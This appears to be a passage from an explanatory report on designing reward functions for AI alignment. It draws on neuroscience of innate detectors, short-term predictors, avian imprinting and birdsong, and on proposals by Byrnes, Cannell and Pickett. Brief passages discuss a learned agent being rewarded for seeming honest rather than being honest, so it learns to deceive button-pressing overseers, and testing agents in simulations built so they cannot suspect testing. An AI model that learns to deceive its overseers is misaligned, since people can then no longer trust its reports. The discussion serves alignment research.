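The animal was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row mattered most. It penalises thirst by 0.04, the penalty at which fitness peaked, although thirst is not part of the fitness measure. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one penalised thirst. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the animal didn't eat often enough.

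The reward function referred to thirst, which worked the same way in every environment. It could not have specified the location of the water, which changed with each lifetime, so the value function learned the route. Designers facing the timing problem can likewise base the reward function on signals that are stable across lifetimes and use the learning algorithm to discover what produces them in a particular world.

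In a second experiment, the grid contained two boxes, and in one condition no food appeared in them during the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function made an opening box slightly less unpleasant than the animal's usual hungry state. Animals with this reward learned to find and open the boxes during the first half of their lives, so they could eat as soon as food appeared, whereas animals with a food-based reward had to start learning then.

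Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that such rewards help because real agents are limited. They simulated a bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The alternative reward function credited the bird for eating worms and also for doing things it had not done recently. This helped a great deal at intermediate planning depths, but gave no advantage to a bird that couldn't plan at all or to one that could plan at least eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm.

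In another version, the bird could see a worm only when standing on it. A bird rewarded only for worms ate about 0.0000086 worms per step, compared with 0.0060 for a bird that moved at random. With the best combined reward, which gave much more weight to novelty than to worms, the bird ate 0.0745 per step. A bird that could keep track of where it had already looked ate 0.1153.

These results show that a proxy can work better as a reward than the real goal, but finding the proxy requires a way to score outcomes. In evolution, the scoring is automatic because successful animals leave more descendants. Singh and colleagues could count meals. A designer who wanted honesty would have to judge the honesty of many complete lifetimes, and the reward code was supposed to supply that judgement. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* notes that trying every candidate reward does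 not scale, and describes later methods that improve a reward function gradually. These methods reduce the computation but still need a way to score the results.

### How a short-term predictor learns

A detector works from birth but recognises only what its wiring allows. Byrnes proposes that the brain extends detectors with short-term predictors, each of which learns to anticipate one hardwired signal by a fraction of a second. In his introductory example, a golfer who often gets hit in the face half a second after somebody shouts "Fore!" soon starts to flinch at the shout.

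A short-term predictor has three connections to the rest of the brain:

- The context is its input, which can include any activity in the world model, relevant or not.
- The output is its current prediction.
- The supervisor is the hardwired signal that it learns to predict. Here, that signal reports a blow to the face.

In the simplest version, the predictor strengthens the connections to its output from context signals that tend to occur about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor fires. A neuron could do this if each connection grew stronger or weaker depending on the activity and timing of the context, the output and the supervisor.

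Byrnes gives no equations, but a linear predictor is enough to show the process. Each context signal xᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the prediction is the weighted sum

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

When the supervisor's signal s arrives, every weight changes by

wᵢ ← wᵢ + ηg(s − y)xᵢ

The error s − y is positive if the prediction was too low and negative if it was too high. Only the weights of active context signals change, because xᵢ is zero for the others. The learning rate η sets the step size. The gate g is normally 1, but another circuit can set it to 0 to pause learning.

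A hardwired detector trains its predictor by supervised learning, which is faster than reinforcement learning because the error shows what the output should have been, whereas a low reward shows only that something went wrong. Evolution can use this method wherever a correct answer arrives shortly afterwards, as it does for flinching, but not for a mathematician whose proof has failed, because nothing supplies the correct next step.

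A hardwired circuit could also trigger flinching, perhaps whenever an object in view grows rapidly. That would protect the golfer from the first ball, whereas a predictor usually has to learn from being hit. But the predictor can use knowledge that genes could not have encoded in advance, such as that this is a golf course or that the ceiling in this room is low. Byrnes sees the circuit and the predictor as complementary.

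### A worked example with a spider

Suppose the supervisor is a spider detector that outputs 1 when something skitters across the visual field and 0 otherwise. The predictor's two context signals are the learned concept "spider" and a signal that is active whenever the person is watching something. Both weights start at 0, η is 0.5, and the gate is open. The person sees three spiders and watches a kettle between sightings.

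| Event | Detector | Prediction | "Spider" weight afterwards | "Watching" weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kettle | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Spider | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Kettle | 0 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Spider | 1 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Kettle | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

After the first spider, the "spider" and "watching" signals get equal credit. Watching the kettle then reduces the weight for "watching", because watching alone doesn't make the detector fire. With more experience, the weights would approach 1 for "spider" and 0 for "watching".

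Now a friend says, "There's a spider behind you." Nothing skitters across the person's visual field, so the detector stays at 0. But the words activate the concept "spider", and the prediction is 0.72. If the brainstem reacts to any prediction above 0.5, the person's heart starts to race.

The predictor was never trained on those words. It responds to them because the world model uses the same concept for seeing a spider and hearing about one. The predictor can generalise only as far as the world model's concepts allow, so if the world model represented the two by unrelated patterns, the friend's words would produce no reaction.

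### Attention and the gate on learning

The example assumed the person was thinking about a spider when the detector fired, but people are often thinking about something else. Byrnes imagines a person daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears in the corner of their eye. If "Taylor Swift" is the active context signal, the update gives it a weight of 0.5, and the person will begin to feel jittery about her music.

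Byrnes thinks involuntary attention prevents this. When the detector fires, it triggers an orienting reflex that turns the eyes and head towards the spider. He proposes that the reflex also changes the flow of information in the cortex. During a daydream, the higher visual areas can represent things that aren't there. Once the reflex directs attention to vision, what they represent has to be consistent with the signals from the eyes. The daydream stops, the concept "spider" becomes active, and the predictor assigns credit to the right signal.

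One objection is that people seem to remain aware of the room around them while they imagine something else. Byrnes replies that some visual areas may represent what the eyes see while others represent what the person imagines. He adds that attention can shift for a fraction of a second without the person noticing. Experiments on change blindness, in which people overlook large changes to a scene, suggest that visual awareness is less continuous than it feels.

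The gate handles a different problem. When the friend mentions the spider, the detector outputs 0, which could count as an error in the predictor's output of 0.72. If the gate were open, this error would reduce the weight on "spider" to 0.36, and the next warning would have no effect. Byrnes suggests that the learning rate is zero unless the person is attending to what they see. The predictor still produces outputs during imagination, memory and conversation, but it learns only when the detector has a fair chance of firing.

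Even then, the detector can fail to fire when there is a real threat. If the person turns round and sees nothing, the gate opens and the weight falls, which is reasonable after a false alarm. But the weight would also fall if the person found a venomous spider sitting still, because the detector would not fire then either.

### Using the prediction in place of the detector

For the friend's warning to cause a reaction, the hardwired circuit has to act on the prediction even though its own detector hasn't fired. Byrnes calls this defer-to-predictor mode. The circuit produces the corresponding reaction and also sends the prediction back to the predictor as its supervisory signal. In the example, s and y are then both 0.72, so the error is zero and the weight doesn't change even if the gate is open.

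When the circuit has strong evidence of its own, it switches to override mode. A spider in plain view sets the signal to 1 whatever the prediction was. The circuit can also override a prediction that has stayed high for a long time without anything happening. Byrnes finds a possible example in a story by the therapist David Burns, who lost his fear of heights as a schoolboy by standing on top of a tall ladder. He was terrified for about fifteen minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished and did not return. On Byrnes's account, Burns's predictors kept signalling danger until the brainstem forced the alarm off, and they learned from the large error this produced.

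If the person's thoughts change while the circuit is deferring, the new prediction serves as the correct answer for the previous one. This is a form of temporal-difference learning, and it lets the predictor anticipate events minutes away. Byrnes thinks the brain's value function works this way. A cold person going upstairs for a sweater feels motivated on the stairs because the predictor already predicts the warmth. Standard temporal-difference learning can be slow because information about a reward moves back only one step with each repetition. But a concept such as "I'm getting lunch" is active both on the bus to the restaurant and at the first bite, so a predictor that uses the concept can learn the connection after a single meal.

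### Generalising upstream and downstream of the reward

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes explains why the brain would need a separate predictor even though a value function can also generalise from a spider in view to one behind the person. The explanation relies on a distinction between generalisation before the reward signal and generalisation after it.

Suppose first that only the value function generalises, which Byrnes calls generalisation downstream of the reward. The agent has received negative rewards for seeing spiders, so it assigns a value of, say, −0.7 to the similar situation "a spider is behind me". But the reward function depends only on the detector, so the reward is 0 whenever the spider is out of sight. With a learning rate of 0.2 and no bite or other bad consequence, the value rises to −0.56 after one such occasion and to about −0.08 after ten, as the agent learns that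 unseen spiders are harmless. Byrnes points out that it could then make itself feel better about a spider by closing its eyes.

If a short-term predictor upstream of the reward generalises, its output helps determine the reward. The unseen spider produces an alarm of 0.72 and a reward of −0.72. The value function learns from that reward, so its estimate moves from −0.7 towards −0.72 and stays there.

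A programmer could write such a reward function before training:

```
def reward(eyes, predictor_output):
    seen = skitter_detector(eyes)
    if seen > 0.5:
        alarm = seen
    else:
        alarm = predictor_output
    return -alarm
```

Unlike `agent_is_honest`, the variable `predictor_output` exists from the first day. Its value is meaningless at first, but its location is fixed, and the detector gradually trains the predictor to respond to whichever learned concepts are associated with skittering things. The programmer doesn't have to find the concept "spider" in the world model, because this training adjusts the predictor's weights until it responds to that concept.

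Like the value function, the upstream predictor could lose its response to unseen spiders, because the detector doesn't fire for them. Byrnes's explanation therefore depends on the gate or on defer-to-predictor mode to keep those occasions from counting as errors. A machine that copied the predictor but updated it at every step would still lose the response, which is the problem the predictor was meant to solve.

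This arrangement also makes the reward depend on what the agent thinks. For example, someone might realise that a confusing remark they heard an hour ago was a compliment. The realisation triggers a reward, even though nothing around them has changed.

### What neuroscience supports

Neuroscientists widely agree that the brain does some supervised learning, at least in the cerebellum, where the standard account comes from work by David Marr and James Albus around 1970. They agree less about what supplies the correct answers. Byrnes suggests that the cerebellum learns to predict signals from elsewhere in the brain and body, and sends them early to reduce delays. He estimates that it contains about 300,000 predictors by dividing its 15 million output neurons into groups of 50, a group size taken from mice.

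Byrnes proposes that the predictors that matter for reward are mainly in the amygdala and nearby regions, in dozens or hundreds of small groups of neurons. Each group has genetically fixed connections to a particular circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem. One group might always control goosebumps, for instance, while experience determines which thoughts activate it. He cites a 2023 study by Lischinsky and colleagues of two groups of amygdala neurons that are already distinct in the embryo. In adulthood, the two groups respond in very different circumstances and connect to different cells. This is consistent with genetically fixed outputs, but it doesn't show that the neurons learn by predicting a hardwired signal.

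Dopamine is Byrnes's main candidate for the supervisor. Some dopamine neurons fire when unpleasant things happen, which would be odd if dopamine signalled only reward but makes sense if it also trains predictors of fear or freezing. Byrnes expects such predictors in four of the five regions these neurons reach. Fruit flies have an array of small learning modules that also use dopamine as a teaching signal. A predictor that adjusts more after missed events than after false alarms will fire at the slightest chance of an event, and one with the opposite bias will fire only when the event is nearly certain. Recordings from dopamine neurons in experiments by DeepMind and collaborators suggest that the brain uses a range of such biases when it predicts reward.

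Much of the wiring remains conjecture. Byrnes isn't sure whether dopamine carries the supervisor's signal or the error, or whether the visual detectors are in the superior colliculus or a neighbouring structure. He doesn't know how the brainstem would change the learning rate, though he suspects acetylcholine is involved. He worked through the deferring circuit in his head and has not simulated it. He says he is certain about innate detectors and short-term predictors, and somewhat less certain about attention and the gate.

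Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a related proposal its author made in 2016, that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. Byrnes suggests that researchers could test part of his account by locating an innate face detector, tracing the neurons it connects to, and studying each target as a candidate for the next part of the circuit.

### Errors that pass from detector to predictor

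A predictor can correct some of its detector's mistakes. The detector misses a venomous spider that doesn't move, but recognising the animal activates a person's concept "spider", and the predictor raises the alarm. False positives are harder to remove. Each time a centipede runs across the floor, the detector fires and overrides the prediction, even if the person knows the centipede is harmless, so the predictor learns to respond to centipedes as well.

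Byrnes suggests that detectors for the sight of a face, the sound of a voice, and the touch or smell of another person all activate one signal for the presence of another human. A short-term predictor would then learn to activate the same signal when someone thinks about an absent friend. This is the first step in his account of how brains read other people's feelings.

Honesty has no obvious detector of this kind. The programmer could instead have a person press a button when the agent seems honest, and let a predictor learn which of the agent's concepts predict the presses. But if the person sometimes believes a lie, "this person thinks I'm honest" will predict the presses better than "I'm honest" does, and further training will strengthen that association. One possible remedy is to stop training the predictor early, before the agent can deceive anyone, so that the predictor keeps the simpler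 concept it found first.

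## Innate templates that select a concept early in life

Some young birds appear to learn one concept early and then keep it. A gosling's genes can't describe its particular mother, but they can supply a crude template, such as "a large thing moving nearby", and a limited period in which the gosling learns whatever fits the template. In a normal nest, that is the mother, so the gosling then follows her and not other geese.

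### What goslings and chicks do

*Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) reviews experiments in which newly hatched chicks and ducklings approached almost any conspicuous object, such as a coloured ball or a rotating red box. After an hour or two with the object, they stayed close to it, called in distress when it disappeared, and avoided unfamiliar things, even though it gave them no food or warmth. Biologists call this process filial imprinting.

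The birds have some initial preferences. Ducklings follow objects larger than a matchbox and peck at smaller ones. Chicks prefer red and blue to yellow and green, and movement makes an object more attractive. But chicks imprint on a stuffed hen no faster than on a red box, and in some experiments they took longer. Species also differ in how much their genes specify. Konrad Lorenz found that greylag goslings would follow a human keeper but curlew chicks would not, and concluded that curlews hatch with a more detailed template of a suitable companion.

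The chick learns more detail than the template contains. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes chicks that could press a pedal to see a coloured stimulus. After 15 minutes with one colour they worked to see a new one, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. This brief preference for novelty could lead a chick to look at a real hen from several sides. A later review, *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026), reports that after four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed fowl, chicks could distinguish it from another with similar plumage.

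### Byrnes's "mommy" predictor

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches how a bird's brain could imprint on its mother using a short-term predictor, a circuit that learns to anticipate a hardwired signal. He labels this predictor MOMMY. Its training signal comes from a simple image processor in the optic tectum (the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus) that fires when something roughly mother-like is in view. The predictor learns only between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. After that, its error signal is always zero, so it keeps responding to whatever it learned in those three hours.

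A programmer could write such a reward function before the gosling hatched:

```
def reward(age_hours, eyes, visual_activity):
    if 13 <= age_hours <= 16:
        mommy.train(visual_activity, target=mother_like(eyes))
    return mommy.predict(visual_activity)
```

The function `mother_like` can be so crude that a boot satisfies it. The output of `mommy`, like that of the spider predictor, has a fixed location, so the reward circuit can read it. The gosling gets reward for being near the imprinted object and looking at it, and its value function learns to assign high value to plans for reaching the object.

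Closing the learning window changes which errors last. The spider detector retrains its predictor for life, so harmless centipedes keep setting off the alarm. The MOMMY predictor stops learning once its three-hour window closes, so a cow that walks past a three-week-old gosling doesn't retrain it. But if the gosling saw only a boot during those three hours, it can't correct the mistake of treating the boot as its mother.

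Byrnes offers the sketch as an exercise and says he hasn't read the imprinting literature deeply. Real imprinting windows are less strict than the one in his sketch. An influential study found that ducklings' responses peaked about 15 hours after hatching and had almost vanished by 30 hours, but Bolhuis cites another in which chicks began to follow a new object as late as ten days after hatching. The window seems to close largely because of imprinting itself. A bird attached to one object avoids others and so gets little chance to learn them. If experimenters force it to stay near a new object, it can become attached to that one too.

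The first attachment can also return after a second has displaced it. In one experiment, chicks lived with a coloured ball for three days, then with a ball of another colour for three more, and came to prefer the second. When another team repeated this and then isolated the chicks for three days, their preference for the first ball returned. The biologist Patrick Bateson proposed that the brain can recognise many objects but has limited room for the links that make an animal approach what it recognises. In his account, the first object takes up much of that room, and its links weaken with disuse but can recover.

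In Bateson's account, an early choice becomes hard to replace even if nothing switches learning off. There is also evidence that a chemical signal controls when imprinting can happen. McCabe reports that injecting a thyroid hormone extends this period by several days, and that blocking the enzyme that produces the hormone prevents imprinting. A designer could copy either method. Bateson's would let an agent recover from a bad first choice, but would also let later experience displace a good one.

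A young bird also has to sleep to keep what it has learned. McCabe describes an experiment in which chicks spent two hours with a rotating red box. One group then rested in the dark for six hours, while a slowly turning wheel disturbed the other group about every half hour. The groups swapped conditions for the next six hours. In the final test, chicks that had rested first directed 85% of their approach towards the red box, compared with 56% for the others. A score of 50% means no preference.

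### How lesions separated two preferences

The neuroscientist Gabriel Horn and his colleagues traced the learning to a small region of the chick's forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM). Chicks don't imprint if researchers remove this region on both sides beforehand. According to *Mapping the Neural Substrates of Recent and Remote Visual Imprinting Memory*, lesions made less than three hours after training also disrupt the memory, but within about a day a second memory system outside the IMM can support it.

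In 1984, Horn and McCabe compared several of these lesion experiments and found that removing the IMM eliminated a learned preference for a coloured box or cylinder but only weakened a preference for a stuffed jungle fowl, a bird resembling the chicken's wild ancestor. So something outside the IMM was drawing the chicks to the fowl.

Mark Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn tested this in 1985 with chicks hatched in the dark. They showed some a rotating stuffed fowl, some a rotating red box, and others only white light. Two hours later, the chicks that had seen an object tended to prefer it when given a choice between the two. A day after training, that learned difference remained, but all three groups had shifted towards the fowl. In 1986, Johnson and Horn found that IMM lesions, which severely impaired imprinting, did not stop the preference for the fowl from developing. Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn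 confirmed in *Predispositions and learning* (1992) that the shift towards the fowl occurs even in chicks trained on the box.

*Embryonic Exposure to Valproic Acid Impairs Social Predispositions of Newly-Hatched Chicks* reports the opposite pattern. Researchers injected eggs with valproic acid, an epilepsy drug. The chicks lacked the normal innate social preferences but imprinted on artificial objects about as well as untreated chicks. Since either the innate preference or the learned one can fail without the other, the two must depend at least partly on different mechanisms.

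The innate template is loose. Chicks liked a stuffed fowl with its head, wings and legs in the wrong places as much as an intact one. They preferred the intact fowl only when the alternative was a box covered with small pieces of fowl skin. A head and neck were enough to attract them, and later work identified the arrangement of eyes and mouth as the important feature. The chicks approached a stuffed duck just as readily, and even a polecat, which is a predator. The preference appeared only if the chicks had received some stimulation, such as handling.

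This research influenced ideas about human babies. Johnson, whose team later tested newborns with schematic faces, helped propose that babies also have one system that directs them towards faces and another that learns the faces they see.

### A label or a nudge

The experiments don't establish how the template influences learning. In Byrnes's account, a detector marks certain moments as examples of the target. McCabe describes a theory without such labels, in which the template influences learning by changing what the chick experiences. The innate preference makes the chick approach lifelike things, and a separate process learns the features of whatever the chick is near.

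In 1989, Bolhuis and colleagues waited until chicks had developed the preference for the fowl, then exposed them to a red box. The chicks still learned the box. If they could learn only from examples that triggered a head-and-neck detector, they should not have learned a box, which has neither. A cruder detector for size and movement could still supply the label, so the result doesn't rule out Byrnes's mechanism.

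His suggestion about the optic tectum has less support. McCabe reports that a marker of neural activity in the tectum did not differ significantly between chicks that preferred an intact fowl to a scrambled one and chicks with the reverse preference. That study concerned the preference for a fowl's features, not the response to any large moving object, so the cruder detector could still be in the tectum.

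Having two imperfect systems may help chicks recover from imprinting on the wrong object. In 1988, Bolhuis and a colleague showed chicks a box on one day and a stuffed fowl on the next, or the reverse. Seeing the fowl second changed the chicks' preferences, but seeing the box second had little effect. *Fetal blockade of nicotinic acetylcholine transmission causes autism-like impairment of biological motion* suggests a mechanism for this correction. Imprinting on any moving object releases thyroid hormone, which prolongs the imprinting window and strengthens the attraction to lifelike things, so a chick that imprints again is more likely to do so on a real animal.

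### A song as a learned standard for reward

In imprinting, the template selects something to approach, whereas a young male zebra finch selects a standard for judging his own singing. According to Nautilus' *What Birdsong Says About Motivation*, the father sings to his hatchlings during feedings, which ensures that they hear the right song. The young bird memorises it and later practises up to 10,000 times a day without any obvious external reward.

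Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, stress that the bird learns the standard for its song. Genes can't specify the father's exact song, but they can build a circuit that stores a song and later signals how far the bird's own singing departs from it. The rule "reward a close match to the stored song" can therefore exist before the bird has heard anything.

Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues looked for the resulting reward signal in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016). As adult finches sang, the researchers sometimes played a sound over a chosen syllable so that the bird heard itself make a mistake. Dopamine neurons fired less just after a distorted syllable and more at the moment when a distortion could have occurred but did not. The size of the response depended on how often distortions occurred. Dopamine neurons respond in much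 the same way when an animal gets less or more food than it expected, and the pattern matches the error term in temporal-difference learning.

Gadagkar's group studied young birds' ordinary practice in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, 2025). Dopamine rose during successful attempts at singing and fell during unsuccessful ones, according to the Simons Foundation's *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning* (2025). This makes it less likely that the neurons responded to the added sound only because it was unpleasant, without comparing the song with a memory.

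A second team, Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), published similar results the same month in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*. They found that young finches need both dopamine and acetylcholine to learn their song, but that only dopamine tracks how well they sing. According to Nautilus, dopamine was elevated whenever the birds sang, regardless of quality. Singing may therefore be rewarding in itself, with an additional signal for singing well.

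Dopamine remains important after a bird has learned its song. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (Xiao and Roberts, 2026) reports that as a song matures, bursts of dopamine move from later parts of the song towards its beginning. Suppressing dopamine signalling at the start of adult songs made the songs deteriorate gradually and severely.

None of these recordings shows how the brain makes the comparison. Gong and colleagues propose that one circuit both stores the father's song and measures errors. In their simulations, a network receives the sound of a song along with timing signals from a brain area that controls singing. Its connections change until the network cancels the expected sound at each moment. After the network has learned the father's song, a correct performance produces little activity, and a wrong note produces more because nothing cancels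 it. The network therefore produces an error signal without being given one.

The team tried four versions of the network. The one that learned through its inhibitory neurons best matched recordings from adult finches, including recordings made after the birds had become deaf. During training, this version first became more sensitive to errors in general, and then the song that produced the least activity moved towards the father's. A simple reinforcement learning agent that used the error signal as its reward learned to copy the pattern of frequencies in a real bird's song.

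A designer could use this method wherever a good performance resembles a stored example. It works for song because the father's singing and the son's are both sounds, which a fixed circuit can compare moment by moment. But two honest acts may have no sights or sounds in common, so comparing them requires a concept of honesty. Storing an example of an honest act therefore doesn't remove the need to find that concept.

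### From movers to hands and gaze

A crude template can also start a chain of learning in which each concept helps the learner find the next. Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman demonstrated this in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (2012) with a computer model that learned from unlabelled videos to recognise hands and the direction of a person's gaze. Babies learn both early, although hands are small, change shape constantly and make up little of what a baby sees. A program that only collects common visual patterns can easily overlook hands.

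The model's only built-in clue was what the researchers called a mover event, in which a moving patch of the image reaches a stationary patch and the stationary patch then moves or changes. A hand picking up a cup is an example. Detecting such an event requires no knowledge of hands or cups. The model then learned in stages:

1. It collected the image patches that had set other things in motion, most of which showed hands.
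2. From these patches it learned what hands look like, so it could recognise a hand that wasn't touching anything.
3. It also learned where hands usually are in relation to the rest of the body. Appearance and position each helped it find examples that the other had missed.
4. People usually look at an object as they take hold of it. The model therefore used the direction from the face to the point of contact as the correct answer for where the person was looking, and learned to estimate gaze from the face alone.

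Mover events worked better as a teaching signal than the other cues the researchers tried, but they define a hand poorly. Mechanical arms and rolling balls can also cause them, and a hand at rest causes none. The template works because hands cause most mover events in ordinary scenes. If a model spent its early training in an automated factory, the same template would probably teach it to recognize robot arms instead.

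By the fourth step, the model uses one learned concept to learn another. In this way, genes that specified only mover events could lead indirectly to a detector for gaze. But each step depends on a regularity in human behaviour, and designers would need to find a similar chain leading to honesty.

### Proxy matching as a procedure

Cannell, who writes on AI alignment, thinks evolution used this strategy repeatedly. He calls it proxy matching and regards imprinting as one case. His proposal amounts to four steps:

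1. Genes build a simple circuit, the proxy, that responds to something correlated with the target.
2. The learning system develops many concepts of its own, one of which represents the target.
3. During a critical period, the brain finds the learned concept whose activity best matches the proxy's and connects it to the relevant drive.
4. The learned concept gradually takes over from the proxy.

The proxy only has to distinguish the target from the other concepts that exist during the critical period, when there may be few others that fit it well. It can do this without describing the mature concept.

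Suppose a gosling's critical period consists of 100 moments, and a detector for large moving things fires in 40 of them, 38 times for the mother and twice for a passing cow. In four other moments, the mother is in view but sitting still, so the detector doesn't fire.

| Learned concept | Moments active | Moments active with the detector | Correlation with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 42 | 38 | 0.88 |
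| Grass | 80 | 34 | 0.10 |
| Large moving thing | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |

The detector easily separates the mother from the grass. But if the gosling has also learned the concept "large moving thing", that concept matches the detector perfectly, and a search for the highest correlation will select it. The gosling would then follow cows. The same problem arose when a person pressed a button to reward honesty.

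Ending the critical period before broad concepts form could prevent it, as could limiting the search to the part of the brain that represents the appearance of individuals. Cannell accepts that matching alone is probably not enough. He imagines training a cat recogniser on photographs, a fifth of which show cats, with a poor cat detector supplying the labels. A flexible learner could reproduce the detector's mistakes. He suggests the learner accept an image only if the detector would probably call it a cat and it resembles the things the learner's world model came to know during training. The learner might then reject a stuffed animal that would fool the detector. He describes this idea only loosely, and it would fail if the detector's mistakes were common during training.

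Cannell wondered whether the proxy might sit beside the learned concept in the amygdala. Byrnes expects it to be in the brainstem, because visual signals reach the amygdala only after at least one stage of random mixing, and an innate detector can't learn to adjust to that mixing.

### The failures it predicts

If proxy matching is correct, it should go wrong when an animal's early surroundings are unusual or when something resembles the target closely enough to trigger the proxy. Cannell lists several apparent cases:

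- A young bird without its parents imprints on a person, a box or a glider.
- People feel attracted to pictures of people, and even to abstract human shapes.
- Brothers and sisters who grow up apart may be attracted to each other. People usually feel no attraction to those they grew up with, which Cannell explains by a circuit that identifies relatives by their familiarity in childhood.
- People get angry at inanimate objects.

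Some of these cases support his theory better than others. An innate detector that was never replaced by a learned concept could also respond to a picture or cause anger at a jammed door. Imprinting and the reaction to childhood companions are better evidence because the error depends on whom the animal met early in life. Experiments on sexual imprinting fit this pattern too. Bolhuis describes male zebra finches raised by Bengalese finch parents. Males with at most one zebra finch sibling preferred Bengalese females exclusively as adults, while many of those with two to four zebra finch siblings directed some of their courtship songs at zebra finch females.

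One reader objected that the proposal didn't show how genes reliably locate a learned concept. Cannell answered that the process is reliable only if early life is sufficiently normal, and that he would expect the failures. This answer is reasonable for geese, whose mothers are nearly always present when they hatch. Designers of a powerful AI would want a lower failure rate, but they could also control its early surroundings far more closely.

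The chick experiments raise another problem for the fourth step, in which the learned concept replaces the proxy. After a chick has imprinted on a box, its preference for fowl-like objects continues to grow and influences its later choices. Attachments are also less fixed than Cannell suggests. In one experiment that Bolhuis reviews, chicks lost their preference for a familiar hen after four hours apart. Birds therefore provide good evidence that a rough innate signal can help select a learned target, but weaker evidence that the learned target then fully replaces the signal.

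### Cannell's simulated worlds and the missing proxy

In 2022, Cannell proposed using proxy matching to make AI systems care about people. Developers would raise brain-like agents in closed simulated worlds that contain no information about computers or the outside world, so the agents would have no reason to suspect they were being tested. The developers would watch how the agents treated one another and keep the designs that reliably produced altruistic agents.

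The proxy would find the agent's learned model of other people's interests. Cannell's preferred target is other people's empowerment, meaning their ability to influence their own future. Almost everyone needs some of this ability, whatever their goals, so an agent could help people without a complete list of those goals. As with the gosling, a simple signal would pick out the learned concept during a critical period, and the agent would then value what the concept represents.

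This is easier in a simulation because the code already tracks every character. If the designers want a signal for whether a villager is injured or locked in a room, they can read it directly. Byrnes pointed out that the agent would eventually have to train again in the real world, where no such variables exist. He asked whether anyone could write a program today that computes the proxy, and then test it on a walk around town. If not, he wanted to know what research would make it possible. His objection applied about equally to empowerment, happiness and flourishing, because there was no working program for any of them.

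Cannell's first answer was to figure out how the brain's empathy system works. He thinks people reveal their emotions through facial expressions, tone of voice, blinking and pupil size, and that innate circuits in other people detect these signs. An AI could have similar detectors to help it find its learned concept of what someone else feels. His second answer was to use interpretability tools to find the circuit for that concept in one trained agent and use it as the proxy in the next.

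Cannell also cited brain-imaging research on emotion as evidence that such work was possible. A scan can show which parts of a person's brain respond to an emotional film, but an AI would need a program that works from its own cameras and microphones. His first answer therefore proposed a research programme but did not include the code Byrnes had asked for. Byrnes was already trying to reverse-engineer human social instincts, and the two found that they largely agreed about what to study.

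## Recognising a concept by its relations to other concepts

Hardwired detectors and innate templates both depend on the target having a sensory feature that a fixed circuit can detect. A designer who can't know how an agent will encode a concept may still know how that concept relates to others. Someone with an unlabelled road map of France could probably find Paris, because so many motorways meet there, and then work outwards to identify other cities. Similarly, a designer could describe a concept's relations before training, and the reward function might use that description to find the concept once the agent has learned it.

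### A beaver and a stream of unlabelled letters

*The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (Pickett, Nain and colleagues, 2024) begins with a beaver that people had raised since infancy. It built a "dam" out of household items inside their house without being taught. Its drive to build seems to involve something abstract, such as "stackable object". A genetically specified module that linked particular sights and sounds to particular movements would presumably fail if a surgeon rerouted a baby beaver's optic nerve to its auditory cortex, and this beaver had no branches or mud to trigger such a module. Pickett and colleagues would like to build similar drives into machines, for example a module that gives any robot a drive to pick up rubbish, whatever sensors it has.

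Their experiment is a much simpler version of this problem. A neural network receives a stream of about two million images, each standing for one letter of text from English Wikipedia, without spaces or punctuation. The images have no labels to show which letter each one represents, or even whether two images represent the same letter. After training, the network has to recognise a chosen word in new images. The main test word was "fnord", a term from the *Illuminatus!* novels that rarely occurs in ordinary text.

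The team used two "fonts". One has handwritten letters in mixed upper and lower case. In the other, photographs stand for letters, so any picture of an apple means "a", a bed means "f" and a bus means "n". The team also scrambled the pixels so the network could not rely on the usual layout of an image.

Sorting the images by appearance doesn't solve the problem. A handwritten "a" can look more like an "o" than a crossed "z" looks like an uncrossed "z". When the team sorted the handwriting into 26 clusters and gave the clusters the best possible labels, only 29% of the images got the right letter.

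The network's only built-in knowledge of English is a fixed table of the probabilities that one letter follows another, such as 14% for "h" after "t". The table doesn't show what any letter looks like.

### How pairs break a tie

A language with three letters is enough to show why pairs help. Suppose "a" is followed by "a" half the time and by "b" half the time, "b" is always followed by "c", and "c" is always followed by "a". In a long text, half the letters will be "a", a quarter "b" and a quarter "c". The learner sees this stream in an unknown font:

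● ● ▲ ■ ● ● ▲ ■

The circle makes up half of the stream, so it must be "a". The triangle and the square are equally common, so single-letter frequencies leave two possible readings.

| Reading | Decoded stream | Letter frequencies | Probability of the seven transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ▲ is b, ■ is c | aabcaabc | fit | 1/16 |
| ▲ is c, ■ is b | aacbaacb | fit | 0 |

The second reading is impossible because "c" never follows "a" in this language. In English, "h" and "l" are about equally common, each making up about 3.67% of the letters in the Wikipedia text, but "h" follows "t" far more often than "l" does.

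Relations between pairs of concepts don't always determine which concept is which. If "a" always led to "b", "b" to "c" and "c" back to "a", the learner could shift all three labels by one place and the table would fit just as well. A relational description identifies a concept only if no other assignment of concepts satisfies the same relations.

### The loss function

In the three-letter example, the learner could tell which images showed the same symbol, which made the task an ordinary substitution cipher. Pickett and colleagues have to train a network to group the images and name the groups at the same time. For image i, the network outputs a probability eᵢ(j) for each letter j. The table supplies a second prediction for the same image, based on the network's output for the image before it:

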